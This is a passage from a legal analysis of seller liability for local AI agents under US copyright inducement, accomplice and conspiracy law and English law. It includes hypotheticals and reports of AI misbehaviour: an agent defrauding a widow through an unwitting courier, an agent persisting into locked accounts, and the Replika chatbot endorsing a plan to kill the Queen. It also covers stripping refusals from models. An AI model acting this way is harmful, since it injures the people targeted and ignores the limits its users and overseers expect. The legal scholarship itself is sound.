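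Footnote 12 substantially protects the seller of a local agent in copyright cases. If the seller does nothing to encourage infringement, it is not liable merely for shipping an open-weight model without adding safeguards.

### Isohunt and LimeWire

In *Columbia Pictures Industries v. Fung* (2013), the Ninth Circuit became the first appeals court to uphold liability under the inducement rule, according to Platzer and Lundy (2013). The Ninth Circuit covers California, so its reading of *Grokster* binds federal judges who hear AI cases there.

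Gary Fung ran isoHunt and three similar websites. They indexed torrents, which are small files that tell a download program where to find a film or an album. Fung argued that *Grokster* did not apply because he had not written the download programs or the system they used, and so had distributed no "device". The court disagreed. It reasoned that a copy shop that advertises its willingness to copy copyrighted books induces infringement even if it uses somebody else's machines. By the same reasoning, a company that runs a repository of agent skills could be liable for inducement even if it sells no agent.

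The court divided the rule into four elements: the defendant distributed a product or service, users infringed, the defendant had the object of promoting infringement, and its conduct caused the infringement. The second element was easy to prove. The film studios' expert estimated that 90% to 96% of the material available through the torrents was infringing or very likely so, and the court said that Fung would have lost on this point even if the margins of error were tripled. The third element usually decides a case, and the court read *Grokster* as requiring "a high degree of proof" of it.

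In *Arista v. Lime Group* (2010), a New York trial judge, Kimba Wood, found that the company behind the file-sharing program LimeWire had induced infringement. According to the law firm Skadden (2010), she considered the company's awareness of substantial infringement, its efforts to attract infringing users, its efforts to help them infringe, its dependence on infringement for commercial success and its failure to reduce the infringement. The legal news service Out-Law reported that the company had advertised itself as a replacement for Napster and that its search functions suited people looking for copyrighted recordings.

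LimeWire used a filter to stop people from sharing songs bought in its own online store, but did not apply it to other companies' songs. Skadden's *Arista Records v. Lime Group Summary* (2010) quotes Wood's conclusion that failing to use existing technology to create meaningful barriers is "a strong indicator of intent to foster infringement". On its own, that conclusion comes close to what footnote 12 forbids, though Wood had plenty of other evidence. It is also less persuasive after *Cox*, in which the Supreme Court excused a provider that had done little about piracy.

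Wood found inducement without deciding whether LimeWire had enough lawful uses to meet the *Sony* test. *LimeWire Smacked Down for Inducing Copyright Infringement*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that she wanted more facts on that question. An agent seller that encouraged infringement should likewise expect to be liable for inducement even if a survey shows that most of its customers behave lawfully.

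### The AI cases

Inducement is still a basis for liability after *Cox*, but it may no longer be a claim of its own. Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* (2026) reports that the court in a music publisher's case against Meta dismissed a separate inducement claim and treated inducement only as a way to prove contributory infringement. This mostly affects how lawyers draft complaints, since they need the same evidence either way.

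The main AI decisions on inducement concern image and video generators. The earliest is *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Its facts are the closest to those of a local agent because Stability AI distributed its image model, Stable Diffusion, for free and people could run it on their own computers. Artists alleged that the company induced users to infringe. They cited its chief executive's remark that Stability had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them, as well as academic work showing that such models sometimes reproduce their training images.

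Stability replied that one isolated word could not prove it intended to promote infringement, and that the artists did not dispute the model's many lawful uses. The judge let the claim continue. He thought it plausible that Stability had created the model "to facilitate that infringement by design". He left for later whether the reproductions were deliberate or, as Stability said, a glitch.

The decision is now a weak guide because the judge inferred intent in large part from how the model worked, which *Cox* no longer permits for a product with substantial lawful uses. An executive's boast that a model can reproduce its training images might still count as encouragement, but it describes what the model can do without inviting anyone to use it that way.

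The evidence for the claim in *Disney v. MiniMax* is much stronger. MiniMax runs Hailuo AI, a video generator that it markets as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. alleged that MiniMax's advertisements on TikTok, Instagram and WeChat showed generated versions of their characters, and that it paid Instagram users to promote the service with similar images (Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026)). According to the law firm Offit Kurman, MiniMax also sponsored tutorials on producing scenes such as "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park".

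MiniMax argued that *Cox* ruled out the contributory claim because the company had neither induced infringement nor tailored its service to it, according to AI Law Wiki's *Disney Enterprises v MiniMax*. Judge Stanley Blumenfeld let the case proceed on 22 May 2026. According to Loeb & Loeb's summary, he regarded the targeted advertising as an affirmative step to induce infringement. He wrote that the studios had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts" of infringement, according to MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026). The studios still have to prove this, but advertisements that show the infringing result are close to what the Supreme Court called the classic instance of inducement.

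The studios' case against Midjourney, which is before a different judge in the same federal court, will test weaker evidence of encouragement. In July 2026 Midjourney asked for judgment on the contributory claim without a trial. It argued that *Cox* protects a provider whose service some users exploit, and that the studios had alleged no affirmative encouragement (MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026)). It also said it had neither displayed copyrighted material nor encouraged users to produce any (Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026)).

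The studios responded that Midjourney was misreading *Cox* and that the decision leaves room for claims of intentional promotion (Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). In its August reply, Midjourney accused the studios of relying on unreasonable inferences and on the conduct of third parties (MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026)). Judge Kronstadt had not ruled by mid-October (PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026)). The studios are right that *Cox* still allows inducement claims. But if Midjourney's account of its own conduct is accurate, whether they have alleged enough to support such a claim is a closer question than in *MiniMax*.

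### Slogans and refusal rates

These cases suggest that a plaintiff will usually need to point to several choices by the seller of a local agent to show that it meant to promote misuse. Most such choices also have an innocent explanation, and the standard of proof is high. The same evidence can matter outside copyright. Accomplice law, which the Supreme Court applied to gun makers in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), has its own test of intent, and some bans on particular tools explicitly mention marketing.

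The slogan "No refusals" describes the product without naming any unlawful use, and a crime novelist has a good reason to want an agent that doesn't refuse requests. Sony's advertisements are a helpful precedent for the seller. They urged people to "build a library" of recorded programmes, which Souter noted was not necessarily infringing.

A slogan is stronger evidence of intent to promote misuse if the seller aims it at people who want to break the law. StreamCast's draft advertisement never mentioned copyright, but Napster users would have understood what it was offering. An agent seller would be doing something close to this if it advertised with "Banned by the big AI companies? Start here", especially if it paid for the advertisement to appear beside searches for pirated books. The comparison is imperfect, because most of Napster's files were copyrighted, whereas AI providers refuse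 requests and close accounts for many reasons, some of them mistaken. A plaintiff would therefore need evidence of what the banned customers were likely to want.

The meaning of an advertised refusal rate depends on the test used to measure it. Some tests use harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. A low refusal rate on such a test means that the model refuses honest users less often. Other tests use openly harmful requests, such as writing a phishing email. A seller that prominently advertises "Refuses only 1%" on that kind of test is telling buyers that the model will help with crimes, and will have trouble arguing that it hoped to attract only lawful users. A researcher, however, may publish the same figure for good scientific reasons.

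### The default model and bundled skills

The default model matters because many owners will never change it. But the seller may have picked an uncensored model for ordinary reasons, such as that it fits the machine's memory or that customers complained about refusals during lawful work.

A seller that removes the refusals from a cautious model is in a more difficult position, because it has acted rather than merely failed to act. Removing refusals also makes lawful work easier, however, so its purpose is ambiguous, and a court should look for other evidence before treating it as encouragement. A plaintiff might compare the removal with StreamCast's blocking of organisations that monitored its network, but that blocking served mainly to hide infringement. Selective safeguards would be more damaging. A seller whose agent refuses to copy the seller's own paid skills but readily copies everybody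 else's software has repeated LimeWire's mistake.

The way a seller presents a bundled skill may be evidence that the seller encouraged misuse, even if the skill is too versatile to be a tailored product. A book downloader's menu that offers "this week's bestsellers" resembles the Morpheus feature that let users search for "Top 40" songs, almost all of which were certain to be copyrighted. The seller could answer that the menu also works with lawful e-book shops and libraries, which would be convincing if the skill actually connected to them.

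### Tutorials and customer support

Tutorials can be strong evidence because they show customers what to do. In *Grokster*, the Supreme Court cited a 1963 patent case in which demonstrations by sales staff supported liability for inducement, and another case about a manufacturer that demonstrated and recommended infringing configurations of its product. A video that teaches security testing on a practice network has a lawful purpose even though some viewers will misuse the lesson, but there is no lawful purpose in a video that shows the agent removing the copy protection from a current bestseller and posting the file online.

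It also matters who made the tutorial. MiniMax allegedly paid for its promotional videos, which makes them easy to attribute to the company. The seller of an agent has a good argument that it is not responsible for what an enthusiast posts independently. That argument weakens if the seller sends the video to its customers. Grokster's newsletter was treated as evidence of its intent even though it only linked to articles about the popular music its program could find.

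Technical support does not create liability by itself. A seller can explain why a browser tool keeps crashing without asking what the customer is browsing. It is different if an employee fixes the agent for a customer who wrote that it stopped halfway through copying a streaming service's films for resale. In *Grokster*, the companies' answers to questions about playing copyrighted films helped prove their purpose. One careless reply by a junior employee would prove much less than a pattern of such replies or a help page on the subject.

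Many sellers now use chatbots to answer support messages, so they may offer an excuse like that of Grokster's founder, who said he had not properly read his email. The excuse is stronger if no human saw the message. A plaintiff would then focus on the chatbot's instructions and on whether anyone at the company reviewed its conversations.

### Pricing and internal messages

Pricing is usually weak evidence that a seller meant to promote misuse. A seller that charges once for a device earns the same whether the customer organises recipes or pirates films. A subscription or a fee for each task gives the seller an interest in heavy use, but that matters only if heavy users mostly infringe. Charging more for an uncensored model is also ambiguous, because the higher price may cover the work of altering the model for a small professional market or may reflect what pirates will pay. A commission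 on sales of pirated films, however, would leave little doubt that the seller meant to promote infringement.

Internal messages can establish a seller's intent when all the other evidence leaves it unclear. The Supreme Court relied on StreamCast's draft advertisements without knowing whether the company ever published them, because they showed its purpose either way. In *Arista Records LLC et al v. Lime Wire LLC et al* (2011), Judge Wood of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York admitted staff emails, employees' forum posts, talking points from a public relations firm and Google's records of the search terms on which LimeWire had advertised. She also admitted evidence of conduct too old to support a claim, because it could show what the company intended later. She excluded forum posts that one employee wrote after leaving the company. LimeWire's former chief technology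 officer, whom the record companies had also sued, gave them a statement as part of a settlement.

An engineer who writes "people will use this to pirate books" may be raising a concern, and the message proves only that the company knew of the risk. If colleagues respond by changing the product, the exchange helps the seller. If the marketing manager replies that pirates are the company's best customers and asks how to reach more of them, the exchange is evidence that the company meant to promote misuse. Developers of open-source projects often discuss changes in public, where a plaintiff can read years of messages without a court order.

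### One device sold in three ways

Suppose a company sells a small computer with agent software that can browse the web, manage files and run commands. A customer has the agent copy a real retailer's website, including its photographs, to a similar web address. Shoppers pay the fake shop for goods that never arrive. The price, hardware and crime are the same in each version below.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
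|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Refuses many harmful requests | Same as A, with an uncensored model as an optional download | Uncensored model already installed |
| Advertised for | Email, calendars and paperwork | The same tasks, plus security testing and fiction | "Clone any online shop and take orders tonight" |
| Skills supplied | General office skills | Office skills and a kit for testing the owner's network | Scripts that copy shops, write fake reviews and send bulk messages |
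| Retailer's copyright claim against the seller | Fails | Probably fails unless other evidence shows that the stated uses are a pretext | Probably succeeds |

The retailer owns the copyright in its photographs, so it can rely on *Grokster*. But it has no case against the seller of version A, because that seller did nothing to encourage the copying. This is true even if the customer replaced the cautious model with an uncensored one and the seller knew that some customers would.

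In version B, the seller names testers and novelists as customers, and both have a real need for fewer refusals. It also makes the uncensored model a deliberate choice by the buyer, though this matters less than the advertising. The retailer would look for evidence that the named customers were a pretext, such as the company advertising mainly on a forum for fraudsters, or staff putting the word "novelists" in quotation marks when discussing sales. Without such evidence, the seller should win even if it suspects that some buyers are lying about their plans.

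A company that wants version C's customers could therefore escape liability by selling version B and keeping quiet, even though the fake shops would do just as much damage. Souter defended the rule on the ground that punishing only purposeful conduct leaves legitimate commerce alone. That is a good reason to protect honest sellers of version B, who would otherwise be liable for strangers' crimes, but it also means a plaintiff can hold dishonest sellers liable only if they leave evidence of their purpose. Many will, because a business that depends on criminals has to let them know what it sells.

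The advertisement for version C is evidence that the seller meant to promote infringement. Its slogan promotes copying, the script does the copying, and the retailer can identify a customer who used it to infringe. The computer's many lawful uses do not protect the seller, and a notice that the scripts are "for educational purposes only" would be hard to believe when the advertisement promises orders tonight. The shoppers who lost their money own no copyright in the photographs, so *Grokster* gives them no claim. They could use the same advertisement as evidence of the seller's purpose, but they would have to sue under the law on fraud and assisting fraud.

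## When does a seller become an accomplice to a customer's crime?

To hold an agent's seller responsible for a customer's fraud or break-in, the victims or a prosecutor must show that the seller took part in the crime. Under US law, selling a lawful product to someone who will misuse it is generally not enough, and courts look for evidence that the seller wanted the crime to succeed.

### Aiding a crime and agreeing to one

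Under section 2 of the federal criminal code, anyone who aids and abets a federal crime faces the same punishment as the person who commits it. Someone must commit the crime, and the helper must do something to further it and intend it to succeed.

Conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime. Under the general federal statute, at least one of the conspirators must also take a step towards the crime. The conspirators are guilty even if they never carry out the plan. Suppose a customer tells a seller that he means to empty his employer's bank account, and the two agree that the seller will set up an agent for the job. If the customer backs out before attempting the theft, the seller has not aided a theft, but both may still be guilty of conspiracy.

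Victims can sue helpers too, although not under every statute. In *Cox*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that Congress ordinarily says so expressly when it wants to make people liable for others' wrongs. A victim whose federal claim rests on a statute that does not mention helpers may therefore have to turn to state law, and many states recognise a claim for knowingly assisting fraud. Justice Sotomayor wanted to apply this general law of aiding and abetting in *Cox*.

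### Sugar and morphine

The defendants in *United States v. Falcone*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1940, sold sugar, yeast and cans, some of which ended up at illegal stills around Utica, New York. Prosecutors charged them and 63 other people with conspiring to run 22 stills. Some of the sellers seemed to know where their goods were going. One registered his yeast company in a cousin's name. Another refused to give a distiller credit, telling him, "your business is too risky".

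The Court ruled for the sellers because the evidence did not show that they knew of the conspiracy, and nobody can join an agreement without knowing that it exists. At most, the evidence showed that they knew buyers were making illegal spirits. *Falcone* does not protect every seller of ordinary goods, though lawyers often cite it as if it did. Prosecutors had not charged the sellers with aiding the distilling itself, and the Court left open whether knowing about the conspiracy would have been enough to convict them.

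In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), a mail-order drug wholesaler in Buffalo relied on *Falcone*, decided three years earlier, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld its conviction. The company had sold morphine to John Tate, a doctor in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. The Court cited testimony that an average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Between November 1937 and January 1940, Tate bought 79,000 tablets of twice that strength, roughly 175 times the normal amount of morphine.

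In 1936 the federal Bureau of Narcotics warned the company that doctors with drug convictions were using it as a source. About 27% of 204 convicted doctors were its customers, though the country had more than 1,350 wholesalers. At the bureau's request, the company stopped listing lots of 5,000 tablets, but it kept offering lots of 500 and 1,000 at a discount. When Tate ordered 1,000 strong tablets and 100 weaker ones on a single form, the company sent the strong ones and advised him to reorder the others separately. It attached a red sticker suggesting that he plan ahead and use its discounts, and three days later he ordered another 1,000 tablets.

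The Court accepted that knowing about a crime is different from intending it. But it found that the company had gone beyond knowledge to "informed and interested cooperation", because it encouraged sales whose profits it knew could come only from Tate's illegal trade. The Court called this a "stake in the venture". It did not matter to the Court that nobody from the company had ever met Tate, since people can conspire by post. The same reasoning applies to a web shop that never speaks to its customers.

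The product also mattered. Anyone could buy sugar, but the law allowed morphine to be transferred only on official order forms. A discount on sugar attracts new lawful buyers, but patients' need for morphine hardly grows when the price falls, so aggressive selling mostly supplies the illegal market. Large orders that would only look suspicious for sugar can therefore prove that a seller of morphine knew of the misuse. Still, the Court accepted that a few careless sales of morphine might not amount to conspiracy, and neither might a longer series in which the seller knew of the misuse but did nothing to encourage it.

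A general-purpose agent is much closer to sugar. Anyone may buy one, and sellers can advertise to find new customers with lawful uses, such as help with paperwork. But a particular order can still make the customer's criminal purpose clear. Suppose a customer wants 200 devices, each able to run 50 dating profiles under invented names, and asks how soon the agents should mention a family emergency and request money. A seller that replies with a volume discount and a set of tested scripts acts much like Direct Sales.

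### Platforms and guns

The modern test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh*. Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that lets victims of terrorism sue those who aid it. They alleged that the companies knew the group was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, removed too little of its material, and recommended its posts to interested users.

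Congress had pointed courts to a 1983 appeals court decision about a burglar who killed a man during a break-in. The burglar's partner had kept the books and handled the proceeds for years, and the court held her liable for the killing. Under its test, someone must commit a wrong that causes injury, the helper must be generally aware of playing a part in illegal activity, and the helper must knowingly give substantial assistance. To decide whether assistance is substantial, judges consider the nature of the wrong, the amount of help, whether the helper was present, the relationship between the parties, the helper's state of mind and how long the help lasted.

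According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2023), the justices thought that applying this framework rigidly could be inadequate for claims about internet platforms, so they asked whether the companies' conduct amounted to "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". All nine agreed that it did not. The platforms were open to almost everyone, the recommendation systems treated terrorist posts like any others, and the main complaint was that the companies had failed to stop the group. The Court compared the companies with people who deliver mail that happens to help criminals.

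The justices also wrote that strong evidence of either knowledge or assistance can make up for weaker evidence of the other. The seller of a fully local agent will usually know less about its customers than Twitter did, but its product may do far more to carry out the crime. Twitter carried messages, while an agent can write a fraudulent message, send it, answer the victim's questions and pursue payment. The seller should still win if it treated the criminal like any other buyer, because even extensive help must be conscious and culpable. Citing *Direct Sales*, the opinion left room for liability where a business provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells especially dangerous goods.

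Two years later the Supreme Court applied this reasoning to manufacturers. Mexico had sued seven American gun makers and a distributor over weapons that reached drug cartels. A federal statute shields gun companies from most lawsuits over criminal misuse, with an exception for companies that knowingly break gun laws, including by aiding a dealer's illegal sales. The Court held 9–0, in an opinion by Justice Kagan, that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the companies aided illegal sales (SCOTUSblog, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, 2025).

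Mexico complained that the manufacturers kept supplying dealers they knew sold to traffickers, and that they imposed too few controls on those dealers. But it did not identify particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had assisted. The Court rejected the idea that a manufacturer becomes the accomplice of every independent retailer it fails to police, in an opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025). Kagan wrote that a failure to act is rarely enough without a separate legal duty to act, and that a claim of assisting a whole category of crimes needs evidence of pervasive and systemic help.

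Mexico's remaining complaint was about the design and marketing of the guns, which included military-style rifles that cartels wanted and pistols with Spanish names and images from Mexican history. Kagan answered that many ordinary customers legally buy the same rifles, and that the pistols may appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans. Mexico also objected that the manufacturers had not made serial numbers harder to remove, but Kagan concluded that this failure did not show they had joined with the criminals.

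This helps the seller of an uncensored agent. A model that rarely refuses appeals to crime novelists and security testers as well as fraudsters. The seller can also compare missing safeguards, such as logs that a user cannot delete, to the guns' removable serial numbers. The seller would have much more trouble defending the slogan "Clone any online shop and take orders tonight", because few honest customers want to take orders through a copy of someone else's shop. Victims of that shop could also identify the fraud and the customer who committed it, which Mexico could not do for the gun sales.

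Howe (2025) reports in *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers* that Justice Jackson agreed with the result because she thought Mexico was faulting the industry for practices that "legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit". A seller could make the same argument about releasing uncensored models wherever lawmakers have considered restricting them and decided not to.

Transnational Litigation Blog's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit but Denies Blanket Immunity* explains that the decision does not fully protect even gun manufacturers, which have their own liability statute. Sellers of AI agents have no equivalent statute. They can use Justice Kagan's account of aiding and abetting in their defense, but a victim who cannot prove aiding and abetting may still sue them for negligence or for selling an unsafe product.

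### NanoCore and Phantom Secure

Taylor Huddleston, a programmer in Arkansas, wrote a remote-access program called NanoCore and sold it for $25. Support staff use such programs to repair computers from a distance, and Huddleston initially said he had designed NanoCore for schools, small technical firms and parents. It could also steal passwords, read messages and secretly switch on a webcam. Criminals used it to attack more than 100,000 computers.

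Prosecutors did not need to show that Huddleston had broken into any computers himself. He advertised NanoCore on Hack Forums, a site popular with aspiring hackers. He also ran a licensing service called Net Seal, which helped another programmer sell a tool that secretly recorded what people typed. Before his plea, he said he had told customers not to break the law and had used Net Seal to disable the copies of some who did. But in July 2017 he pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions and admitted that he had intended people to use NanoCore maliciously. In February 2018 a judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison.

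Like NanoCore, a local agent runs on ordinary computers, can read files and operate programs, and has legitimate uses in technical support. Huddleston's licence checks gave him some control after the sale, but occasional enforcement did not protect him from criminal liability. The webcam feature is a more important difference. NanoCore could hide from the person whose computer it controlled, whereas owners of a general-purpose agent know that it is on their computer. A seller that adds a feature for secretly installing an agent on other people's machines loses much of the benefit of this difference.

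Vincent Ramos ran Phantom Secure, a Canadian company that sold modified BlackBerry phones. The company removed the camera, microphone and ordinary internet access, and sent encrypted messages through its own servers. It charged $2,000 to $3,000 for six months' service and sold mainly to organised criminals, although encryption is legal and executives or lawyers might also want such a phone.

Much of the evidence of intent came from Ramos himself. He told undercover officers posing as drug traffickers that he had made the phones for their business too. The company also erased phones remotely when it learned that police had seized them. In October 2018 Ramos pleaded guilty to a racketeering conspiracy, admitting that he had run the company as a criminal enterprise that helped drug traffickers. The court sentenced him in May 2019 to nine years in prison, and he agreed to forfeit $80 million.

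Remote erasure can protect people who lose their phones, but Ramos's company used it to destroy evidence for customers it knew were in trouble with the police. The seller of an agent could end up in the same position by remotely deleting a customer's conversation history after an arrest. A seller may have no such power over a fully local agent, which would remove one way of becoming an accomplice.

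Both men pleaded guilty, so no jury weighed the innocent explanations and no appeal court ruled on them. The convictions therefore don't show how much evidence a jury would need to convict.

### Roman Storm and Tornado Cash

Roman Storm's case did go to trial. He helped create Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain, which is a public record of cryptocurrency payments. Users paid into a shared pool and later withdrew the same amount to a new address, which made it hard for outsiders to link the deposit to the withdrawal. People have lawful reasons to do this, because anyone who knows their Ethereum address can otherwise see what they receive and spend. From 2020, nobody, including Storm, could alter the core programs. The founders never held users' money.

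Prosecutors said criminals had laundered more than $1 billion through Tornado Cash, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. The prosecutors focused on what the founders still controlled and earned, particularly the website most people used to access the service and the digital tokens whose value rose with its popularity. The jury saw messages in which the founders discussed a theft of about $600 million, and a photograph of Storm in a T-shirt showing a washing machine with the Tornado Cash logo. The messages are good evidence that Storm knew about the thieves. The T-shirt is weaker evidence because it could be a tasteless joke about the service's reputation.

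In August 2025 the jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. It could not agree on the charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions. The conviction rested on section 1960(b)(1)(C) of the licensing statute, which covers moving money the defendant knows to be linked to crime. A specialised statute like this, which depends on what the defendant knew, may be more dangerous for sellers of agents than the general law of accomplices.

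Storm asked the judge to set the conviction aside. In late April 2026, with the prosecution still going, his lawyer, Keri Curtis Axel, told a reporter that the Justice Department could not claim to have changed course while it kept pursuing the case (Bitcoinist (2026)). Unless a later ruling has ended the case, it is still unfinished and a poor basis for predicting how an appeal court would rule on developers.

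### The Justice Department's policy on developers

The department's current position began with an April 2025 memo from Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general. Bloomberg Government's *Justice Department Scales Back Cryptocurrency Enforcement* (2025) reported that the memo limited cryptocurrency prosecutions to areas such as terrorism, drug cartels and crimes against investors. The memo also restricted charges for breaches of licensing rules. The pseudonymous journalist L0la L33tz pointed out in *The DOJ Crypto Memo Is Not A Carte Blanche* that this restriction did not cover the subsection used against the developers of Tornado Cash and Samourai Wallet, a bitcoin privacy app.

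The department addressed that gap two weeks after the Storm verdict. In *Acting Assistant Attorney General Matthew R. Galeotti Delivers Remarks*, Galeotti, the acting head of its Criminal Division, said that prosecutors would bring no new charges under the subsection against a third party if the software was truly decentralised and did nothing except automate payments between users, and the third party had no custody or control of the users' assets. He also stated the wider principle that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". Under that principle, someone who contributes to an open-source project without specifically intending to help a crime is not criminally liable, and developers of neutral tools should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse.

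Blanche, by then acting attorney general, repeated the message at a bitcoin conference in April 2026. Lowenstein Sandler's *Crypto Brief* (2026) reports that he invited developers' lawyers to contact his office to make sure prosecutors were following the memo. But his promise, as Bitcoinist quotes it, covered only coders who were not "helping and knowing" that a third party was using their work to commit crimes. Galeotti required a specific intent to help, so Blanche's wording seems to protect fewer people. WilmerHale's *DOJ Signals Approach to Digital Assets* (2025) likewise advises companies to assess the risk of knowing how people use their software, and to keep records showing what they cannot control.

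The policy is reassuring for sellers of fully local agents, but it is a weak basis for a business. It is about digital assets, although Galeotti called the law "technology neutral" and his account of intent applies to any federal crime. It does not bind state prosecutors. A critic quoted by DL News objected that it is only a policy of prosecutorial discretion and leaves the department room to find other charges. Federal prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges, so a future administration could charge someone for what they sell today.

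Congress has considered a firmer rule for cryptocurrency. The CLARITY Act would stop the law from treating developers as money transmitters if they do not control customers' funds, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *The CLARITY Act Protects Software Developers While Promoting Responsible DeFi Innovation*. The bill failed a procedural vote on 15 September 2026, with 49 of the 60 votes it needed, and was not law in October (Sumsub (2026)). The protection for developers would not cover someone who intentionally helps a fraud.

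People who operate a service for criminals can still be prosecuted. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov for running Bitcoin Fog, a service that mixed customers' bitcoin to hide its origin. But Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* describes a dispute about where the trial should have been held and whether forensic evidence reliably linked Sterlingov to the service, so the ruling gives little guidance on how to judge the intent of someone who only writes software.

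### English law and the seller who merely believes

English law on ordinary accomplices resembles US law. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, explains that an accessory must assist or encourage the crime and intend to do so. The encouragement can be slight. In one case, the Court of Appeal thought it would be enough for a husband to answer "oh goody" on hearing that somebody planned to kill his wife.

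Section 45 of the Serious Crime Act 2007 goes further. A person commits an offence by doing something capable of assisting a crime, believing that the crime will happen and that the act will assist it. A seller can be liable without wanting the crime to succeed, even if the customer never commits it. A wholesaler who sold sugar to a man he believed was about to distil illegal liquor with it would therefore be at greater risk in England than the sellers in *Falcone* were.

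The Act has a defence for people who acted reasonably in the circumstances, which should protect most sellers of general-purpose agents. The Act's wording also fits poorly when a seller merely expects that some unknown buyer will eventually misuse the product. The risk of liability is much greater once a customer describes a particular plan. If a buyer tells an English seller that he needs the agent to break into his former employer's accounts, the seller should refuse the sale, even if it hopes he fails.

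### When the agent chooses the steps

Huddleston's customers chose their victims and ran the program themselves, but the owner of an agent can give it a goal and leave the rest to the software. Krook argues that this turns AI from a tool into an actor and may lead to crimes for which nobody is responsible. Whether anyone is responsible depends mainly on what the user wanted.

Suppose a user tells an agent to get a particular widow's savings by any means. The agent poses as a suitor, writes to her for a month and hires a courier who thinks he is collecting ordinary documents. The user intended the theft, even though he didn't choose the romance scam. The law has long treated someone who commits a crime through an unwitting person as the real offender. Section 2 of the federal criminal code also punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if he performed it himself. The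 user is therefore guilty and the courier is not, while the seller's liability depends on the same kind of evidence as in *Direct Sales*. The user and the agent cannot be conspirators, because conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people.

The courier example is plausible because agents can hire people for errands on a website called RentAHuman. Krook quotes a job from February 2026 that asked someone to meet the agent's owner in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. He also reports that some users call the site a scam, so the site shows that such hiring is possible, but not that it is common.

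The case is harder when the user's request is lawful. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user asking an agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material to write it. The user wanted only a report, the developer supplied a general-purpose product, and nobody can sue or prosecute the software. Mukherjee and Chang conclude that the agent's independence keeps the user and developer from being held liable.

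A seller generally cannot be an accomplice if no person committed a crime, however badly the agent behaved. But some offences require only recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk, and a user who lets an agent run after seeing it guess passwords may be guilty of one. A user who sees what the agent is doing and tells it to carry on may have the necessary intent from that moment. Civil claims for negligence or a defective product do not require anyone to have committed a crime.

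The same problem arises when the software encourages a crime. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had told a chatbot on the app Replika about his plan, and it replied, "That's very wise." Krook thinks a human who wrote this would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but did not focus on the liability of Replika's maker. To prove the company was an accomplice, prosecutors would have needed to show that someone there intended to encourage such crimes, and a program that flatters every user is poor evidence of that intent.

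Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts use an agent's behaviour as evidence about its designers. Courts would treat the agent's pursuit of a goal as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for reasonable care. They would then map how each person's choices contributed to the harm.

The proposal is more useful for negligence than for accomplice liability. Developers train agents to keep going when they meet an obstacle, because customers want their tasks finished. An agent that tries a second way into a locked account may only be showing this general persistence, which is weak evidence that its seller wanted it to break in. The seller's standing instructions are much better evidence of what the seller wanted. If the seller tells the agent to try common passwords whenever a website refuses it entry, someone at the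 company chose to write that instruction, and prosecutors can use it without a theory of artificial intent.

A seller does not know something merely because the agent it sold has processed it on a user's computer. A user may type that the money is coming from pensioners who think they are paying a tax bill, and the model may use that fact in its response, but this does not make anyone at the seller aware of the message. A court might attribute an employee's knowledge to the company, but the agent is legally property, not an employee. The result could change if the program sends the message back to the seller and a member of staff reads it.

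Local agents may make users' intent easier to prove. OpenClaw keeps transcripts of what its owner asked for, whereas a person who commits fraud by telephone leaves little record of his reasoning. Investigators who seize the computer may find the whole plan there, unless the owner has deleted it. Prosecutors can also pursue a helper without convicting the main offender, as long as they prove that somebody committed the crime. This matters if the user is anonymous, another situation that worries Krook.

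Krook proposes new offences to close the remaining gap. Users and the people whom agents hire would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and anyone who knowingly bypassed an agent's safeguards would commit an offence based on intent. The rule for hired people is harsh if it covers a courier who had no reason to suspect anything. Strict liability for users would not automatically make the seller an accomplice, since a helper normally needs a guilty state of mind even when the main offender does not. Krook therefore proposes separate offences for developers, covering public harm and systemic risks. Legislatures that want to hold sellers liable for crimes nobody intended would need offences of this kind, because they cannot achieve this by extending accomplice law.

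## Which laws ban selling a tool because of its purpose or design?

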